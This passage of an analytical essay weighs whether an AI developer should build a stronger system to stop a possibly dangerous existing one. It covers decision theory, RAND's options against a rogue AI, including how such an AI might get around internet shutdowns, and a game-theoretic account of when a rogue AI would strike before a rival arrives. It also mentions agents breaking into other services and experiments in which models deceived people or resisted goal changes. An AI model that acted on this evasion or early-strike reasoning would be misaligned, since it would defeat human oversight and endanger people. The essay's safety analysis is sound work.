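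If the investigation detects only a tenth of dangerous systems, it has almost no benefit. An alarm then raises p from 10% to 18%, barely above the 16% needed to justify building, and the overall chance of survival rises by less than 0.04 percentage points. If the false alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, an alarm would raise p to just under 16%. The investigation would then be worth nothing, because the developer would hold whatever the result.

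Investigating also takes time, but the delay reduces safety only if the developer would otherwise build at once. Suppose p is 50% and r is 5%. Holding gives a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, building at once gives about 86%, and building only if a conclusive investigation finds a dangerous system gives 88%. The advantage of investigating over building at once disappears if an existing dangerous system has more than a 6.6% chance of causing a catastrophe during the investigation. That limits the investigation to about seven weeks at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, or about eight months at 0.1 a year. Both figures assume that the new system would still work as well after the wait.

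Nobody knows the hazard rate. In his essay *We simply do not know*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses the same problem for regulators making decisions with unknown probabilities. Lack of data can be a good reason to delay a decision, but estimating the harm from the delay usually requires the missing data.

### Keeping the choice open

Even a developer that has no investigation planned may learn more over time. Economists have a way of valuing that possibility, which they first applied to decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is uncertain. People who leave it alone can still build later, but if they build now, they can't restore it after learning that it was worth more than they thought. Leaving it alone therefore has extra value whenever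 people may learn more, even if they aren't averse to risk.

The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It is closely related to the value of information discussed above, but *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the two are distinct and that one sets a bound on the other.

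Holding off on building usually looks like the choice that keeps an AI developer's options open, because the developer can wait this month and build the next. It can also undo building a model, but only while every copy is on the developer's own secure computers.

A developer can lower r by making the new system easier to switch off. In the example with p at 10%, r was 5%, above the limit of 3%. If the developer could catch half of all dangerous new systems and shut them down in time, r would fall to 2.5% and building would be the better choice. But a system under tight restrictions may be less useful against the danger. If the restrictions raised h' from 20% to 30%, the limit on r would drop to about 2%, and the developer should hold off.

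Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". Some greenhouse gases remain in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence about climate change may lose the chance to act on it. Sunstein argues for spending something early to stay flexible. A dangerous AI that gained computing power or spread to new machines during a pause would create the same problem.

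A developer could prepare the data, hardware and containment for a stronger model without committing to train it. It could then build the model quickly if an investigation found a dangerous system. The 97.6% chance of survival calculated above depends on this ability. A developer that had dismissed its staff and sold its chips could not act on the findings. However, preparing also makes it easier to go ahead without good evidence.

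### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Everything so far has relied on numbers that a developer would mostly have to guess. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks AI may be an example. He asks whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

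Rough limits on a probability may be enough, however. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the bottom of that range. Similarly, a developer with an r of 5% should build only if p is above 16%. It should wait if it is confident that p is between 1% and 10%, and build if it is confident that p is between 20% and 50%. The range leaves the decision open only if it includes 16%, as a range of 5% to 30% would.

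A developer in that position could treat the two possibilities as equally likely, which would make p 50%. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because having no reason to think one possibility is more likely is not a reason to think they are equally likely.

Other rules don't use probabilities. The best known are maximin and minimax regret. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates them with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the iron would save the lake, another thinks it will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

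| Choice | Iron saves the lake | It recovers anyway | It dies anyway | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst result, which here is to do nothing. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its result and the best result any option could have given in that state. If the iron would have saved the lake, for example, the regret from doing nothing is 7. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is to add the iron.

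The scientists' three opinions are much like the possibilities an AI developer faces: the new system would defeat the dangerous one, there is no dangerous one, or it is too late. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he favours maximin. Chisholm and Clarke, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

In the AI example with r at 5%, holding gives a 50% chance of survival if a dangerous system exists and 100% if not, while building gives 76% and 95%. The lowest chance of survival is 50% for holding and 76% for building, so a developer following maximin builds. The largest regret is 26 percentage points for holding and 5 for building, so a developer following minimax regret also builds. Both would build even if they thought the dangerous system was very unlikely to exist.

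In this table, maximin amounts to assuming that a dangerous system certainly exists, and minimax regret amounts to assuming that p is 50%. Maximin favours building if r is below 37.5%, and minimax regret does so if r is below 17%. For a developer that puts p at 10% and trusts that figure, the limit is 3%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. If r were 25%, for example, maximin would favour building and minimax regret would favour holding.

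A rule known for its caution leads a developer to build a possibly dangerous machine to fight one that probably doesn't exist because the calculation treats p as completely unknown but r as a reliable 5%. There is little justification for treating them differently. If the developer doesn't know whether the new system would be dangerous either, the worst result of building is certain catastrophe, while the worst result of holding is still a 50% chance of survival. The largest regret is 100 points for building and 30 for holding, so both rules now favour holding.

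If the developer trusts h and h' no more than the other figures, the worst case for holding is that the existing system is certain to cause a catastrophe that the new one would have prevented. The worst results of holding and building are then equally bad, and the largest regrets are equal too, so the developer can't use either rule to choose between them.

| What the developer treats as unknown | Maximin | Minimax regret |
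|---|---|---|
| Whether a dangerous system exists | Build | Build |
| That, and whether the new system is dangerous | Hold | Hold |
| Those, and what an existing system would do | No answer | No answer |

Anyone applying these rules therefore still has to make a judgement about probability. They have to decide which figures are good enough to use, and that choice determines the outcome.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that policymakers should use maximin for AI, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, because regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe even if nobody can measure that risk precisely. The argument is strong if the worst result of caution is slower progress. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the choice that way when it examines a proposed treaty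 to halt progress towards superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing, and lost benefits and falling behind countries that do not comply as the consequences of wrongly halting. If a dangerous system may already be running, the consequences of wrongly halting should also include a catastrophe that a stronger AI could have prevented.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the decision-maker must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be credible. In his example, you choose between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or are shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people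 would take the second. But every option open to an AI developer may have an unacceptable worst outcome, and in that case maximin can't guarantee an acceptable minimum.

A developer that keeps following maximin, with r fixed at 5%, faces another difficulty. Once it has built the new system, it can't be sure that this one is safe, so by the same reasoning it should build a still stronger system as protection. After five rounds, the chance that at least one of its own systems has caused a catastrophe is 23%. Sunstein similarly worries that societies facing many unquantifiable hazards could ruin themselves by spending whatever it takes to remove each one.

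### What precaution requires

The precautionary principle is the formal version of "better safe than sorry", and it comes in weaker and stronger forms. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment, contains a fairly weak form. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, goes further. It says that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that anyone who proposes a risky activity has the burden of proof.

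Wingspread seems to favour holding, because the developer is proposing an activity and can't prove it safe. But someone who sees the existing system as the threat, and the new one as a measure against it, could use the Rio wording to argue for building. On that reading, doubt about whether the dangerous system exists would not justify delay. The developer would still have to show that building was cost-effective, which again depends on r.

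In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) takes the strong precautionary principle to require regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His main objection is that there are risks on every side in the cases that matter, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that rejects nuclear power because an accident is possible may burn coal instead, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid an AI developer both to build a more capable system and to hold off building one.

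Sunstein thinks people often fail to notice this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so harm from a new activity seems worse than missing out on its benefits. They worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. Many also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a world without its new model as safe. If p is 10% and h is 50%, that world already carries a 5% risk.

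Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, answers that Sunstein attacks an unusually extreme version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms from acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works well for many environmental problems but only partly here. Both dangers are severe, so a principle limited to severe dangers still applies to both. The harms may well be unequal, but a developer has to estimate them to find out which is larger. Randall also accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat, which amounts to the break-even condition in words.

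The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a strict rule under which a decision-maker rejects any option that has some chance, however small, of an outcome below a chosen level. A developer that set the level to exclude catastrophe would have to reject both building more capable AI and holding off, because either could lead to catastrophe.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, tries to avoid this with a consistency test, under which no version of the principle may forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose a developer adopts the rule that any credible chance of catastrophe calls for a precaution. Building a more capable model fails the test because it creates such a chance itself. Simply holding off may also fail, because it leaves the existing danger in place. Defences that don't depend on a new model are much more likely to pass. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the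 least burdensome.

Sunstein accepts weaker forms of the principle and would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and even stronger evidence might justify legal controls. But none of this helps a developer decide what to do if it has already improved its defences and still thinks the remaining danger is large. It then has to compare p(h − h') / (1 − ph') with r, using the best estimates it can get.

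Another argument for caution concerns possibilities that nobody has listed. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) compares an option whose consequences are well understood with one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, counting only the known risks makes the less familiar option look better than it is. The well-understood option is then preferable if the weight given to the unlisted possibilities, multiplied by the extra harm they would bring, exceeds the less familiar option's advantage in the listed ones.

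That could easily decide a close case. With p at 10% and r at 2%, building had an advantage of about one percentage point. Suppose the developer gives a 5% weight to possibilities it hasn't thought of. If building lowered the chance of survival by more than about 20 points in those cases, holding would be better overall. Nobody has experience of a system more capable than any before it, so unforeseen possibilities count mainly against building. But a dangerous system that is already running may do things nobody has thought of, and the longer a developer holds, the more time that system has to do them.

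## Could a more capable AI stop a dangerous one?

In the examples so far, building was sometimes worthwhile because the new system would cut the chance of a catastrophe from an existing dangerous system from 50% to 20%. It would therefore prevent three catastrophes in every five. Advocates of defensive AI seldom put a number on this, but they need four claims to be true:

- People cannot stop the dangerous system by other means.
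- A stronger AI could stop it.
- The stronger AI would act as its operators intend.
- It would be ready in time.

Suppose a developer accepts that nothing else will work, and gives each of the other claims a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The new system then has a 34% chance of preventing the catastrophe. This makes h' about 33% instead of 20%, and if p is 10%, the limit on r falls from 3% to 1.8%. The developer should worry most about whether the new system would act as intended, because if it didn't, it would fail to stop the existing danger and might itself be dangerous.

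### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the most optimistic answer to this question in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He said that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He wanted developers to share their models as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always be behind.

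The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if powerful models were freely available to everyone. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force in most of the country. That is a fair reply about ordinary crime, but a gun can't copy itself, and a society can survive many shootings but could not survive a single global catastrophe.

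Sharing models also speeds up everyone, including the people LeCun wants to keep behind. The well-intentioned side stays ahead only if it has more computing power, more skill or an earlier start. It probably has these advantages over criminals, but not over a large company or a state.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, takes the danger much more seriously but also wants defensive AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argues that regulation would make a rogue AI less likely but wouldn't rule one out, because some countries will have weak rules and some organisations will ignore strong ones. He concludes that people need a "Plan B", and thinks it logical to use smarter-than-human AI to defend against a smarter-than-human enemy.

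Bengio would give the job to a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. They would keep their methods secret, since a rogue AI or a criminal could read a published defence and find a way around it. Their rules would forbid them to use the technology for military or economic dominance. If one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems of similar ability to oppose it.

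Two parts of this plan look weaker now than they did in 2023. Bengio expected rogue AIs to come from recently published research, so a secret network could hope to be ahead of them. If Mills's sources are right, the strongest models are now company secrets, and the network would have to match the companies that hold them. Sharing progress could also spread mistakes. If five laboratories each have a 5% chance of producing a system that turns against its makers, and those chances are independent, all five systems will do so about once in three million cases. If the laboratories share a flawed training method, all five may do so in one case out of 20, leaving no good system to oppose them.

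Bengio also says that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. His plan includes research on that problem, so his essay supports preparing defensive AI but gives little support for building one immediately with existing methods. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still counts rogue AI among three new kinds of catastrophic risk. Another is the concentration of power among strong actors, which a successful defensive AI could make worse if one company or country controlled it.

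### Pivotal acts

A more drastic proposal is to use the stronger AI once, to make sure nobody else can build a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such a step a pivotal act. His example in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* is an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train large models. He used the example only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be, and was not recommending it.

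Yudkowsky also argues that any AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to perform a pivotal act. If he is right, a developer can't get this kind of protection at a low r. He doubts anyone could build the necessary system safely and has since called for an international halt to developing more powerful AI.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to the idea the same year, in an essay on "pivotal act" intentions. A laboratory that plans to disable everyone else's AI by force gives other laboratories and governments a reason to fear it. They may race to gain that ability first, or try to stop the laboratory before it acts. The plan would also damage trust inside the laboratory, because staff would have to work towards imposing their will on the rest of the world.

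Critch thinks the usual argument for pivotal acts moves too quickly from "governments are not regulating AI well" to "one group must act alone". A group with advanced AI could instead use it to demonstrate the danger, then help governments monitor and enforce limits. This would be slower and might fail, but the group would need much less power, and nobody would have to trust that its intentions were good.

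Critch's objections are strongest when p is low and laboratories still have time to persuade others. They are weaker if a dangerous system is already spreading, because persuading governments may take too long. But in that case a ban on new systems is not enough, and the stronger AI has to deal with the existing one.

### What people could do without AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines how the United States might counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States could take quickly and alone, two of which need no AI.

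The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes a voltage surge in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer lists four assumptions that would have to hold for this to work.

An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would have to damage the computers the AI uses, and nobody can know whether it would without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. The United States would also need many warheads, because one explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere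 recover.

Even a successful pulse might harm people more than it harms the AI. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back, while an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire, although the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions hold. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, cutting power to those centres would do less damage than a pulse.

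The other measure is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| What the United States would disable | Main obstacle | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between the largest networks | Most of the companies that run them are probably foreign | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
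| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run the central servers, and many other computers keep copies | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables | Use satellites, domestic lines and private cables |

Disabling the directory might be the easiest method, because nine of the twelve organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the rest are in friendly countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But the directory exists because people find names easier to remember than numbers, and a capable AI would not need it. The shutdown could therefore stop payments and public services while making little difference to the AI. None of the three methods would delete any copies of the AI, so people would still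 have to find and remove them, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. This supports the claim that people would need a stronger AI, but only against an AI that has spread that far. He left out local measures, such as isolating a network, and did not assess what countries could do if they planned together. His judgements are preliminary, and he did not test the tools.

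A developer that suspects a model on its own computers can turn those computers off, as OpenAI eventually did in July. If the dangerous system is a rival's secret model, using Vermeer's measures against it would amount to attacking another company or country. The argument that only a stronger AI can stop a dangerous one is therefore most convincing when the dangerous system has escaped and had time to spread. A developer that relies on this argument should include only such systems when estimating p.

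### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, although they are still highly speculative. He describes two. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

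Digital vermin would have to break into computers and rewrite themselves fast enough to stay ahead of the rogue AI. Vermeer would like them to have an off switch, but says it may be optional because the rogue AI could find and use it. Without one, people would be releasing software that copies itself everywhere, changes as it spreads and can't be controlled, and they would have to get rid of it even if it worked.

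A hunter/killer AI would have to match the rogue AI while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, because an AI that waits for permission may lose to one that does not. But the hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines and overcome their defences. Whether this makes up for the restrictions depends on how much computing power improves an AI's abilities. The advantage disappears if the dangerous system belongs to a rival with its own data centres.

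The outcome could depend on small differences in speed. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1,000 copies. Each day it doubles them, and then the more capable AI deletes 60%. The number of copies falls by a fifth each day, and the last one disappears after about a month. If the more capable AI deletes only 40%, the number grows by a fifth each day.

Delay also matters. If the 60% hunter starts a week late, it faces 128,000 copies and needs about 53 days to clear them. In practice it would have to find every copy, since one left on a disconnected computer could start the process again.

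People have already tried something like this with much simpler software. In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) called Blaster was spreading through Windows machines. Somebody released another worm, Welchia, that got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia apparently worked as intended, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overloaded many networks.

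Vermeer suggests attacking the rogue AI with AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to stop the remaining copies from spreading, and using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The AI tools would go first because they can't reach new computers once the internet is down.

It is also doubtful that a hunter/killer AI would stay within its orders. In the 2026 break-ins, AI agents entered other organisations' systems just to finish their tasks. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to get into at least four other services on the way to Hugging Face. LeCun told TIME that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals and would have no reason to give them a desire to dominate, but the agents in these break-ins acted without any apparent wish for power.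 A hunter/killer AI would need the same skills at a higher level, along with permission to use them on other people's computers.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* points out that a defensive AI has to keep a strong advantage over any hostile one, not just win once. Whether it can depends on how far a technology favours attack over defence. For example, it may be much easier to infect people with a disease than to cure them. It also depends on the alignment tax, which is how much ability or time developers give up to make a system safe. An attacker need not give up either.

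Defenders have a better chance with software, because they can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every affected computer. In 2026 some developers gave selected defenders early access to models that are good at finding such flaws, so that they could fix as many as possible before attackers had an equally good model.

Using AI to find and repair software flaws helps defenders more if the attackers' model would find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and the defenders repair the 90 that their model finds. If the attackers' model would have found only those same 90, it will now find none. But if each model has an independent 90% chance of finding any given flaw, the attackers will probably find about nine of the remaining ten, and one may be enough for an attack.

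A large number of repairs is poor evidence that a system is secure. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities during its pause, but that figure doesn't show how many remain. Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate. Suppose one model finds 90 flaws, a second finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second model found 72 of the first model's 90 flaws, or 80%, so its 80 flaws are probably about 80% of the total. That suggests a total of 100, of which the two models have found 98, leaving about two. If both models tend to miss the same kinds of flaw, however, the true number is higher.

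After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. Attackers can compare the fixed program with the old one to work out what was wrong, so publishing a fix puts anyone who is slow to install it at greater risk. Power stations and hospitals often can't restart their computers at short notice, and a model that is better at finding flaws does little to change that.

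The attack on Hugging Face was a real contest with AI on both sides. But it is a single case, and the defenders had no warning, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more from recent models.

Better software would also leave a dangerous AI other ways to cause harm. Bengio suggests, for example, that a rogue AI might manipulate people on social media or help make biological weapons. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) pairs AI cyber defence with more resilient critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

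### Could a narrower system do the job?

A defensive system might not need to be more capable than the dangerous one at everything. Luke Muehlhauser, an AI policy researcher, quotes LeCun trying to reassure people who worry about machines taking over. LeCun points out that a $30 toy can beat you at chess, and that people are already good at building machines that are superhuman in very narrow areas. He hopes a specialised AI could keep a dangerous general one in check.

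The comparison with chess is too favourable, because chess players have to follow the same rules on the same board. A dangerous AI could respond to a strong defence of computer networks by bribing an employee. But many useful jobs are narrow, such as looking for flaws in code or for unusual activity on a network. A system that does only one of them needs no general ability to plan and no access to other people's machines. Vermeer calls his hunter/killer AI a narrow tool, but it probably wouldn't be narrow, because it would have to break into many kinds of computer and outwit an opponent that adapts.

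Bengio has proposed another way to reduce the added risk, by building an AI that is very knowledgeable but does not act. He, Michael Cohen and their colleagues described this system, which they call Scientist AI, in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

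Scientist AI could defend people by acting as a guardrail. Before another AI acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm. If that chance was above a chosen limit, the action would not go ahead. An AI without goals has no reason to deceive its operators or resist a shutdown. If developers can train a system to have no goals, r should therefore be lower than for an agent of similar ability.

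However, a guardrail works only on an AI whose operator has installed it. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio notes that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove the lines of code that contain its safety conditions. A rogue AI would not submit its plans for approval either. Scientist AI could therefore reduce the danger from a developer's own agents, but against a system at large it could only advise people or check the agents they sent after it. If somebody connected it to a program that carried out whatever it advised, the combination would be an agent.

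Vermeer considers putting guardrails on a hunter/killer AI but fears they could make it too weak to compete. Suppose an operation takes 500 steps and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps. The AI would stop five times per operation on average, and fewer than one operation in 100 would finish without a stop. One person could clear five false alarms in an afternoon, but staff could not clear them for thousands of computers at once.

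The choice between a narrow tool and a general system depends on how much protection the developer would give up in return for less added risk. As an illustration, suppose a narrow tool lowers h from 50% to 40% and adds a risk of 0.1%, while a general system lowers h to 20% and adds a risk of 5%. These are the chances of survival:

| p | Hold | Build the narrow tool | Build the general system |
|---|---|---|---|
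| 10% | 95% | 95.9% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 90% | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 75% | 79.9% | 85.5% |

The narrow tool is worth building once p is above 1%, and it remains the best of the three until p reaches about 23%, even though it prevents only one catastrophe in five. A weak system can be the better choice if it reduces the existing danger and adds almost none of its own, though Yudkowsky may be right that no weak system can end the danger for good.

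Companies have less reason to build such tools than to build general agents. Bengio observed in 2023 that an AI unable to act autonomously would be safer but have far fewer commercial uses. This was one reason he wanted non-profit laboratories to develop it.

### Defences that need no new model

A developer or government can also prepare without training anything. AI companies are already building kill switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A switch also works only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI could have ended its hacking tests at any time before the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not, because its staff misread the warnings.

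Somani and colleagues want developers to set out in advance who should raise an alarm and when, and to hold regular drills. They suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommend stronger security for model weights, and containment measures that are fast and flexible. Containment may not work at all if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so raising the alarm a day sooner may help more than a stronger defence that arrives later.

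Gruetzemacher (2026), who also peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, says very little research deals with what to do after an AI is outside human control. His framework covers containing the AI, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident is less likely to become a catastrophe. Such preparation is useful even if containment fails.

Countries may be able to adapt plans they already have for other disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) builds on China's national emergency system because it has provided a common framework for disaster response since the early 2000s. A Chinese framework for AI safety already includes loss of control as a threat. If both China and the United States had such plans, they could agree beforehand on whom to call and which networks to isolate. Vermeer thinks such planning could make other responses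 possible, including local and national ones that would do much less damage than a global shutdown. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercise also wanted a response plan before the crisis began.

Hardening means making society more difficult to harm, for example by securing infrastructure against attacks from very capable AI. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that hardening, if it worked, would protect people from a rogue AI and also from a hostile state, a criminal or an AI company that tried to seize power. Defenders would not need to know who the attacker was. Hardening is difficult because they would have to protect every important target against methods nobody has thought of yet.

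Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply a similar idea to rivalry between countries. They draw on developments that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. Each superpower built forces that could survive a surprise attack, so the other had less to gain from attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about one. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for resilience, but as part of competing successfully in AI.

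These measures still take money and time, and some of them would use AI. But a developer can often use its existing models to search for flaws or sort through alarms, without training a stronger one. The benefit of a new model is therefore only the protection it adds beyond current models and other defences. Suppose those defences lower h from 50% to 30%, and a new system would lower it to 20%. With p at 10%, holding would give a 97% chance of survival, and the limit on r for the new system would fall from 3% to about 1%.

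## How might the dangerous system respond to a stronger rival?

A capable, dangerous AI system might change its plans if it learned that people were building something to disable it. The calculations so far leave out this possibility and are based on a danger that stays constant until somebody stops the system.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sets out three conditions for an AI to be in strategic conflict with people. Its goals must conflict with theirs, it must be able to plan around what they will do, and it must be moderately powerful, because people can switch off a weaker system and a much stronger one has nothing to fear from them. To respond to a stronger rival, the system must also know that the rival exists. A model that writes code for its developer probably would know, but a copy on a disconnected computer would not.

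Some of the dangers included in p don't meet these conditions. If a rival company's model is dangerous because it obeys its owner, the owner, not the model, will respond. A widely used system that slowly makes people worse at thinking has no plan that it could change in response to a stronger rival.

An AI can meet the conditions without being conscious. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, says words such as "fear" and "goal" can be read as metaphors, because his argument requires only that the system acts as if it had fears and goals. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived people or resisted changes to their goals, but researchers designed those experiments to look for such behaviour. There is much less evidence about what a model would do if a real rival threatened it.

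### Acting before the rival arrives

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find an agreement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may fail even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose one state is growing stronger. It can promise not to exploit its strength later, but no one can hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that it may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

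*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a shift in power must be for a declining state to prefer war. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of what the states are disputing, and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. Fighting now instead of later gains the state Δ(1 − d), but any war destroys d. If the state cares enough about the future, it prefers war when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the state prefers to fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

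The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself.

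*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. A dangerous AI would have a stronger reason to act early than most declining states, because the people building its rival intend to delete it.

Suppose the system has a 0.3 chance of success if it acts now. If it waits until it has more computing power, the chance rises to 0.6, unless a stronger rival arrives first and stops it. If the probability of that is k, waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − k). This is less than 0.3 when k is above 0.5, so the system would then do better by acting now.

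What the system knows about the rival can matter as much as whether the rival exists:

| Programme to build a rival | What the system does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | 60% |
| Secret, with k at 0.8 | Waits | 12% |
| Visible, with k at 0.8 | Acts now | 30% |

In this example, a visible programme still halves the chance of a catastrophe, but it makes the harm come sooner and loses much of the benefit of a secret one. It also leaves people less time to find the dangerous system by other means. An early attack raises h', so the developer could justify less added risk.

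However, a developer can't easily keep a training run secret from a model that works on it. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the programme's safety.

Planned security work could also prompt an early attack. If the system learned that this work would cut its later chance of success from 60% to 25%, it would do better to act now, while its chance is 30%. Defences that work immediately don't create this problem, because they lower its present chance too. If they cut that chance to 10%, k would have to exceed 0.83 before acting early made sense. A developer that fears an early attack should therefore strengthen its existing defences before it starts a visible programme to build a stronger system.

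Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. A developer might similarly build a narrow tool that protects particular targets and can't hunt for copies of an AI. Such a tool would stop less, but it would also give a hidden system less reason to act early.

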